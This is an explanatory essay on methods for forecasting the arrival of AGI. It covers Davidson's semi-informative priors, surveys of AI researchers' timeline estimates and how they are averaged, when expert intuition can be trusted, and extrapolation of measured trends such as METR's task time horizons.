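The formula also requires a date from which to start counting failures. Davidson mainly uses 1956, but one could argue for 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. On that view, the earlier failures are poor evidence because researchers lacked the necessary computing power. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began.

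Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43% under Laplace's rule, from 8.9% to 12% with f = 1/100, and from 4.2% to 4.8% with f = 1/300. The start date matters less when the first-trial probability is low, because each failure then changes the estimate less.

If the count starts in 5000 BC, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%, whatever the value of f. This calculation assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered the same chance of building AGI as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance for f = 1/100 rises to between 4% and 5%.

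### What counts as a trial

The weighting of ancient years raises the question of whether a trial should be a calendar year. A year in which thousands of people work on AI seems more likely to bring success than one in which ten do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI training run so far.

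Counting percentage increases in cumulative research, rather than individual researcher-years, allows for diminishing returns. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, the estimated chance of success in an exponentially growing field would still be at its peak after a thousand years of failure. Davidson justifies using percentages with a standard economic model in which the rate of technological progress is δLA^φ, where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further research. If φ is less than 1, as data on twentieth-century research suggest, each 1% rise in cumulative research raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson then assumes that each such rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in research does too.

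To see the effect, suppose that cumulative research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the rate at which the effective number of American researchers grew between 1930 and 2014. That is about 4.2 trials a year. Davidson put the growth of AI research at about 11%, based on counts of published papers, which makes about 10.5 trials a year. Each calendar year of AI research is then worth about two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With f = 1/300 for an ordinary year, the chance by 2036 is

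40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

or nearly double the 4% from calendar years. Faster growth adds to the past failures as well as the future attempts, but it raises the total because a low first-trial probability makes the failures matter less. The formula would pack still more trials into each year if AI began doing the research itself.

An estimate based on computing is higher but less secure. To convert between research and computing, Davidson uses an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years in which total AI research roughly doubled, better methods cut the computing needed for the same performance 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run costs $100 million by that year and 13% if it costs $100 billion.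 Davidson averages these results with others based on rough estimates of the computation in a human childhood and in all of animal evolution, and reaches 15%. Davidson acknowledges that the biological estimates are speculative and depart somewhat from the report's plan of ignoring how AGI might be built.

The central estimate thus ranges from 4% to 15% depending on the choice of trial. That choice changes the estimate more than any plausible choice of v does and, at the central value of f, more than the start date does. Davidson ranks only the first-trial probability as more important.

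### The estimate for 2036

Davidson gives each version of the formula a starting weight instead of choosing one definition, then lowers the weight of the versions that had made AGI likely by 2020. For instance, a forecaster might start with equal weights on yearly chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 years without success, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. Keeping the weights equal would have given 9.5%.

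Davidson also gives some weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built. Laplace's rule assigns this zero probability, because under the rule the chance of continued failure shrinks toward zero as the years go by. The table shows the inputs to Davidson's three overall estimates.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
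| Start date | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20%) or 2000 (80%) |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The range of 1% to 18% shows what the method gives when someone favors low or high values for several inputs at once. Unlike the ranges in an ordinary timeline forecast, it has no stated probability attached. Davidson set the weights by intuition and published a calculator so that readers could substitute their own.

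### Light bulbs and missing parts

In a forum discussion of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, one commenter objected that AGI research has no clear-cut first trial and that its chance of success could not have stayed the same throughout. The commenter argued that the chance of an invention stays near zero until its prerequisites are in place and then rises steeply. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on an electric light bulb for centuries without success. By the time Thomas Edison made his, there were dozens of working designs, and the first patent was about forty years old.

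Another commenter replied that Edison's work was a series of trials. He tested thousands of plant materials as filaments before carbonised cotton worked, and could have found it much earlier or much later. The two commenters were describing different periods of the same history. Constant odds of success describe the final search fairly well but the centuries before it poorly, and a forecaster who knows only that the goal is unmet can't tell which period the field is in.

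Davidson accepts that constant odds are unrealistic but argues that correcting them changes the estimate little. In one alternative model, AGI needs several independent parts, so success is very unlikely in the early years and becomes more likely later. Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first century of research at 25%, as f = 1/300 implies. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because the model moves probability from the early years to later ones. Using a later start date makes the same correction more crudely.

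This reply works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are still missing. Suppose a forecaster knew that exactly three independent parts remained, and applied Laplace's rule to each. The chance that all three would arrive by 2036 would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one remained. Independence is a strong assumption, since a single advance might supply several parts at once. Even so, the commenter's objection is serious for anyone who knows something about the state of the field. Davidson's formula is much more defensible as a description of ignorance than as a description of how inventions happen.

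### Choices that the reader cannot see

In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Robin Hanson contrasted mathematical papers that state their assumptions clearly at the start with those that scatter them through the text. Davidson's published summary lists the main inputs, but some influential choices are harder to spot, such as the growth rate of a "typical" field and the exchange rate between research and computing. Davidson agrees that the judgements are highly subjective and may not reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. A slightly easier milestone will get the same probability if it leads to the same vague comparisons.

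A related worry is that the method would give a sizeable probability to anything people have failed to do, including turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that alchemy would get different inputs: a much earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability, few active researchers and a higher weight on impossibility. This is reasonable, but it means that the forecaster's prior opinion of alchemy largely determines the result. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, to check whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated. The report did not include such a test, so the case for the method rests on its reasoning rather than on a record of accurate forecasts.

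### Progress that the formula ignores

The formula's only measure of progress is whether AGI has arrived, so a year in which AI became able to write software would count as a failure just as much as a year with no progress. Davidson did this on purpose, and asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not yet exist.

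In 2020 this probably made the near-term probabilities too high, as Davidson pointed out, because the best systems were plainly far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. By late 2026 the same limitation has the opposite effect. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the simple calendar-year formula with f = 1/300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years to the end of 2036. The estimate for 2036 has fallen from 4.2% despite six years of rapid improvement in AI, because the formula takes into account only that less time remains and that AGI has not yet been achieved.

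Davidson defends the formula by saying that a prior is a starting point that should be adjusted for other evidence. A prior is hardly worth calculating when a phone's maker has announced its release date, or when a steady trend can be extended, as with the number of transistors on a chip. The formula also works badly for goals that are nearly certain to be achieved by some date, because it always leaves a long tail of probability on very late dates.

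This method is more useful when people have pursued a goal for a known time but have no agreed measure of how close they are. It then gives a first estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of the solution. People can also use it to test arguments. A sceptic who cites seventy years of failure can work out how far those years should lower the estimated chance of success, and someone who expects success next year can see how much of that confidence must come from evidence of progress.

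## How researchers judge the difficulty of unsolved problems

Davidson's formula uses the number of years of failure but not the reasons the attempts failed. A specialist usually has some idea of those reasons, and may say that a problem looks ten or fifty years away without calculating anything. Forecasters often use such statements as expert priors. The case for doing so depends on what the specialist bases the estimate on, and on whether specialists in that field have had any chance to learn from their mistakes.

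### What goes into a judgement of difficulty

Failed attempts are the most obvious evidence of difficulty, especially when capable people have tried several approaches and all have failed at the same point. The age of a problem is a cruder guide, because it doesn't show how much work people have done on it. A problem posed thirty years ago may have occupied a whole field ever since, or only three people for one summer. Specialists also see a skewed sample, because solved problems drop off their list of open problems, so the ones they know best are those that have gone unsolved the longest.

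A specialist may also see why every known method fails and conclude that solving the problem requires a new tool. This conclusion is often the best-founded part of the judgement, but it doesn't show when the problem will be solved. The tool could take a century to invent, or someone in a neighbouring field may already have it.

People also tend to assume that whatever they find hard will be hard for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their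 own. They may be right, but the same tendency may have influenced their answers, because they know the difficulties of their own work much better than those of nursing or plumbing.

### From a fraction to a date

Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth-mode forecast, found a way to get a date out of specialists without asking for one. In an informal survey that began in 2012, Hanson asked a small number of experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, and hardly anyone had noticed the pace picking up. If x is the fraction covered in 20 years and the pace stays the same, then

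years remaining = 20 × (1 − x)/x

An answer of 10% means half a percentage point a year, so the other 90% takes 180 years.

The idea is appealing because specialists only have to answer questions about the past, which they have seen, and the forecast is calculated from their answers. But the forecast is very sensitive to those answers. An answer of 5% gives a wait of 380 years and one of 20% gives 80, and it's hard to believe that anyone can reliably tell 5% from 10% of the way to something that nobody has built. The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. If one researcher says 5% and another says 15%, averaging the percentages gives 180 years, but averaging the two waits gives about 247.

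The question also assumes that "10% of the distance" has a clear meaning. Nobody has measured the full distance, so researchers have to guess it, and their answers may only reflect how unimpressive present systems seem to them.

The most consequential assumption is the constant pace. Suppose that a subfield covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, but covered twice as much in the second decade as in the first, so 3.3% and then 6.7%. If each later decade again doubles the one before, the next three bring

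13.3% + 26.7% + 53.3% = 93.3%

which is more than the 90% that was left. The wait falls from 180 years to just under 30. Both histories produce the same answer to Hanson's question, and a researcher could easily remember 3.3% and 6.7% as two slow decades.

Later evidence counts against a constant pace. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to compare the first and second halves of their time in their area of AI, and most said the second half had seen more progress. Their median time in the area was only five years, so they were describing a recent and unusually eventful period. Progress could instead slow if the last part of the distance is the hardest. Hanson's respondents each judged a separate subfield, and a subfield's past pace is a poor guide to its progress once a single method, such as training very large neural networks, starts to work in many subfields.

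### Asking researchers for dates

AI Impacts has asked for dates directly in four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 15% (2,778 people) replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, a similar survey of AI researchers by another group had a response rate of 4%.

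To try to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied, AI Impacts paid respondents, sent reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Some bias remained. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those who replied expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a fuller sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. A few people refused because of their views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined after reading the questions. He objected to the questions about risk, not those about timing.

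In their main timing question, Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether this would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and to assume that no major disruption would delay scientific progress.

Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years for each. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for this question) and estimated the probability for each. The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to get a full probability distribution. Gamma distributions are a family of curves, often used for waiting times, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers.

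The combined curve is the mean of the researchers' probabilities for each year. If three researchers' curves give 90%, 5% and 1% for 2040, the combined curve gives 32%, although none of the three believes anything close to that. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%, so it may not match any individual researcher's forecast.

### Four rounds of answers

In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers put the same chance at 2060, so the date had hardly changed after six years of work on language models. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059 and revised it after cleaning the data. In 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2027.

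An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives some perspective on that jump. In a poll taken several years before publication, the median estimate was an even chance by about 2040 to 2050 of a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That is an easier milestone, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Even so, expert opinion has not moved steadily from the distant future toward the present.

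Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for specific abilities changed much less than the forecast for automating every occupation, which came forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Both survey rounds included 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

The shape of the combined curve explains part of this contrast. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) rebuilt the original analysis and found that the 2023 curve for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published date was 2116) and 80% in 2843. Between 50% and 80%, it rises by about four percentage points a century. When a curve is that flat, a few extra points of probability can move the 50% date by decades, so a shift of 48 years may reflect only a modest change of opinion.

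AI Impacts ran the fourth round in 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in 2026. The headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. By then the answers were more than a year old, and the main date had previously moved by 13 years in a single year.

### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

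The gap between the two broad dates is more troubling than the changes from round to round. Grace and colleagues asked a separate random group about occupations. An occupation counted as automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, again regardless of adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. In the 2023 survey they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the occupations date was more than sixty years later in each of the first three rounds.

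Adamczewski published the answers as respondents gave them, before any curve-fitting. The table shows the median answer to each question in 2023.

| What respondents estimated | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
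| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The median respondent in one group gave machines a 30% chance of being able to do every task within 20 years, while the median respondent in the other group gave them a 2% chance of being able to do every occupation.

The answers in the first column also depend on whether respondents filled in dates or probabilities. Those who filled in dates put a 50% chance 20 years away, while those who filled in probabilities gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. In the combined curves, the time to a 50% chance also doubles, from 17 years to 34. Being offered a period of 40 years may make long waits seem normal, and people may hesitate to put a high probability on something dramatic happening within a stated time. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

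They don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations either, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about these jobs may have reminded respondents of specific obstacles. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to leave out the time employers would need to adopt the machines. This mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, also states that the occupations estimate requires economic deployment.

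If respondents did make this mistake, the later date is partly an answer to a different question, and the earlier one is the better guide to capability. If thinking about surgeons and truck drivers made people more realistic, the later date is better. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that many researchers had no settled date in mind, because rewording the question would not move a firm belief by decades. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, since AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same.

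Most readers have seen only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. *2022 AI expert survey results*, which announced the previous round, described its own headline figure as biased because it left out the question about occupations.

### How the method of averaging changes the answer

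Adamczewski proposed a single headline estimate that gives equal weight to tasks and occupations. He also replaced the mean of the respondents' probabilities with the median. In the example of three researchers who gave 90%, 5% and 1% for 2040, the mean is 32% but the median is 5%. If the same three give 100%, 90% and 5% for 2100, the mean is 65% and the median is 90%. The median starts below the mean and later overtakes it because a few extreme answers can shift the mean a lot but have little effect on the median. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined.

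| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean (original method) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean (original method) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The date for an even chance moves from 2047 to 2073, mostly because Adamczewski's analysis includes the occupations question. When he analysed tasks and occupations separately, his method and the original one gave very similar dates for an even chance. Switching from the mean to the median matters more at the ends of the curve, where it changes how much a determined minority counts.

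Averaging the dates themselves would have been worse because a few people gave enormous numbers. The median number of years until a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20, but the mean was 1,310.

The fitted curves also distorted some answers. A gamma distribution can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve changed this to 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

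He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. Merging them stops people from quoting whichever date they prefer, but it averages two contradictory sets of answers to produce 2073, a date that neither group gave. Publishing both dates is less convenient but reflects what researchers said more accurately.

He most strongly recommends showing how widely the respondents disagreed. On the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 60%. The researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked how far their own view of the timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

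### When to trust an expert's intuition

Unstable answers and wide disagreement would be less worrying if AI researchers had a good record on such questions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when experts' intuitions can be trusted. The two started with opposing views. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options.

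Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, meaning that the signs an expert can observe have a stable connection with what happens later. The expert must also have had long practice in it, with feedback quick and clear enough to teach those connections. Nurses who look after premature babies meet both conditions, and some can recognise an infection before blood tests detect it. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but prices are too irregular for them to learn much from it. Kahneman and Klein added that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds. They also warned that the same professional may have real skill at one task and none at a related one.

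That last warning explains an error in physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

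Rutherford met both conditions for the work he did every day. He had fired particles at atoms for decades and seen the results promptly, and he was right that the method wasted far more energy than it released. Most of the particles were electrically charged, so the nucleus repelled them. But his experiments had given him no practice at predicting whether anyone would ever find a better method. A better method needed the neutron, which the nucleus does not repel because it has no charge. James Chadwick had discovered it the year before in Rutherford's own laboratory.

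Szilard had a mechanism but didn't predict when it would work, so he wasn't clearly the better forecaster. He didn't know which element to use and spent years on the wrong ones. By December 1938 he was ready to give up his patent on the idea, the same month chemists in Berlin found the evidence that uranium splits.

The board game Go shows the same division between neighbouring skills. A professional player's judgement of a position meets both conditions about as well as any human judgement can, since the rules never change and every game ends with a result. Predicting when a computer will win meets them less well. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap, and added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in March 2016, beating Lee Sedol by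 four games to one.

Lee himself had expected to win by about that margin. He had studied the games in which AlphaGo beat a weaker professional the previous October and, like other strong players, reasonably judged that the program was playing below his level. But AlphaGo kept improving for five months before it met Lee, and his experience of human opponents, who improve much more slowly, gave him no reason to allow for that.

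Experts were too pessimistic in these two cases, but they can also be too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon forecast that machines would do all human work within twenty years. He and his colleagues had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, which educated people find difficult, so it was natural to expect that easier work would follow. Seeing a room and walking across it turned out to be much harder to program. Simon had real successes and good feedback on them, but only on a narrow set of problems that did not represent human work as a whole. He would also have had to wait until 1985 to learn from the error.

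Intuition that fails the two conditions can therefore err in either direction, so a forecaster can't correct it by always moving the expert's date earlier or always later. These cases also don't show how often experts are wrong. People retell them because the experts were eminent and badly mistaken, while few people tell stories about the many physicists who correctly dismissed a scheme for limitless energy.

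### Experts compared with everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala compared expert and non-expert predictions in their collection of dated forecasts of human-level AI, and could not tell the two groups apart. Both tended to predict that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed. If the experts had real insight into the date, one might expect their forecasts to differ from those of outsiders.

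The study compared the dates that experts and the public predicted. It couldn't show which group was more accurate, because most of those dates were still in the future, but people sometimes cite it as proof that experts do no better. Two groups can give the same spread of dates for different reasons, and the collection mixed careful estimates with remarks to journalists. Still, the finding weakens the case for trusting a date only because an expert gave it.

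Experts do better on questions closer to their work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts came closer than the public or people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The experts still expected slower progress than occurred.

The choice of experts also matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they have also chosen to work where people expect rapid progress and may have a financial stake in it. Academics have less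 of that incentive but also less information, so it isn't obvious which group's judgement a forecaster should trust more.

### What AI researchers are in a position to know

Whether Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold depends on the milestone. A researcher who changes how a model learns may see the effect within hours or weeks, and can repeat this hundreds of times. This is good training for judging whether a similar change will work next month. A researcher who forecasts a test score a year ahead also gets clear feedback, but only once a year, and a new method may change what the early signs mean.

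Neither condition holds for the broadest milestones. No machine has ever become able to do every job, so nobody has learned which signs come before that. A researcher who gives an even chance of it happening by 2047 may retire before finding out how good the forecast was. Many respondents also lacked long practice, since half of those who answered the question in 2023 had worked in their area for five years or less. The same survey asked narrower questions, and respondents had more relevant experience for some than for others. Many had trained a language model themselves, but few can have had practice at judging when a machine would wire a new house (17 years away, by the combined estimate) or solve a famous problem in mathematics (27 years).

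Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, accepts that the survey's forecasts are probably unreliable but argues that they are still worth collecting. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on some view of the future. Without a trustworthy model, Grace would rather base that decision on the stated guesses of many informed people than on the unstated guess of the official in charge. The argument is sound, provided that officials don't treat the forecast of 2047 as a measurement. The spread of the answers is also useful, because it shows that people who understand the technology disagree about whether a milestone is near or far away.

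Experts can also explain what is blocking progress, which is more useful than a date. They know which methods have failed and usually why, so a forecaster can ask them what would remove the obstacle. Rutherford's "moonshine" was useless as a forecast, but he based it on the fact that bombarding atoms took more energy than it gave back, which a practical method would have to change. Someone who had written that reason down in 1933 would have known to look again when an uncharged particle became available. Similarly, if an AI researcher says that a milestone is thirty years away because models can't keep track of a long project, a forecaster can measure how long a project models can manage now and how quickly that is changing.

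## Extrapolating measured trends

A forecaster who has repeated measurements of an AI capability, such as the length of task that models can complete, can draw a line through the results and read off the date when it reaches a milestone. Suppose the best model today completes tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the milestone is a task that takes a month of work, or 167 hours. The length has to double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167). That takes about 52 months if it doubles every seven months, and about 30 months if it doubles every four.

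The arithmetic is simple, but the forecaster has to make several choices first. These include what to measure, a scale on which its growth looks steady (here, the logarithm of the task's length), a type of curve, usually a straight line, and a window of past data to fit it to. Different windows of the same data give doubling times of seven months and four months, and both are defensible. The forecaster also has to choose which value counts as the milestone. Choosing a working year of 2,000 hours instead of a working month adds 3.6 doublings, which take 25 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

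### How well technology trends hold

The best evidence for extrapolation comes from technologies with long price records. Gordon Moore's original law concerned the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, a 2010 paper, describes a generalised version in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Under the rival rule, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two rules often give the same forecast. If cost is aQ^(−b), where Q is cumulative production, and Q grows as e^(gt), then cost is ae^(−bgt), which also falls exponentially with time. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate g changes.

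Béla Nagy and colleagues tested such rules on 62 technologies by forecasting the later part of each record from the earlier part. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year. Ignoring any initial error, doubling the length of the forecast therefore roughly quadruples the logarithmic error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws missed in the same direction and by similar amounts in the vast majority of cases, so using both gives little protection against error.

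Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide a forecast's range should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a steady average amount plus a random shock, and that the effects of the shocks persist. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes. The variance of the error τ years ahead is then

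K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the accumulated effect of future shocks, and the second is the error from estimating the slope from a short record. With K = 0.2 and m = 5, a typical error is a factor of about 1.2 after one year and about 3 after ten. When the forecast horizon τ is longer than the record m, uncertainty about the slope contributes more to the error than future shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows successive shocks to be correlated. When they tested it on 53 technologies, the forecast errors followed the same distribution across technologies and forecast lengths. This is good evidence that exponential trends are worth extending, as long as the forecaster also reports the range of likely outcomes. The evidence applies less well to AI, because ability has no natural unit like dollars for cost, and the AI records are short. A slope fitted to two years of data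 is a weak guide even to the next two.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes much faster than a person would.

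The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear result that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Leaving out failed attempts may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the timings probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people start without knowing the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee about two hours, and probably less for an expert who already knew the project.

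METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the t at which log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter.

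GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, first scored a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is about 2.5 doublings, so someone who needs 80% reliability on tasks of the longer length can expect to wait another 10 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 17 months if it doubles every seven. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so 50% success does not mean an even chance on each task.

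### One chart, several doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. The last column below applies the new figures to growth in the horizon from one hour to 167 hours.

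| Window starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | From 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 48 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 32 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 21 months |

METR rounds the first row to seven months, though 196 days is nearer six and a half. The wait differs by more than a factor of two depending on the window chosen. A long window averages out luck but may include years when progress had other causes. With a short window, forecasters may mistake one good year for a trend.

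The slope also depends on which tasks METR uses, as the middle columns show. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the slope since 2023 steeper, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. Tasks lasting eight hours or more matter most for the newest models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

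On 20 November 2026 METR published another update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167 requires just over two doublings, which would take between seven and eight months at that rate and about 14 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. As a milestone gets closer, the forecast date depends less on the disputed slope and more on the accuracy of the latest measurement.

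### Putting many tests on one scale

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI, the research group behind the guide to Davidson's report, puts their useful life at one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks into a single scale. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

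expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use release dates, so a steady rise in capability over time is a finding and not an assumption of the method.

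The formula also shows why one should not draw a straight line through raw test scores. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. As capability rises in equal steps from 120 to 160, the expected score goes up unevenly:

| ECI | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.5% | 4% | 25% | 72% | 96% |

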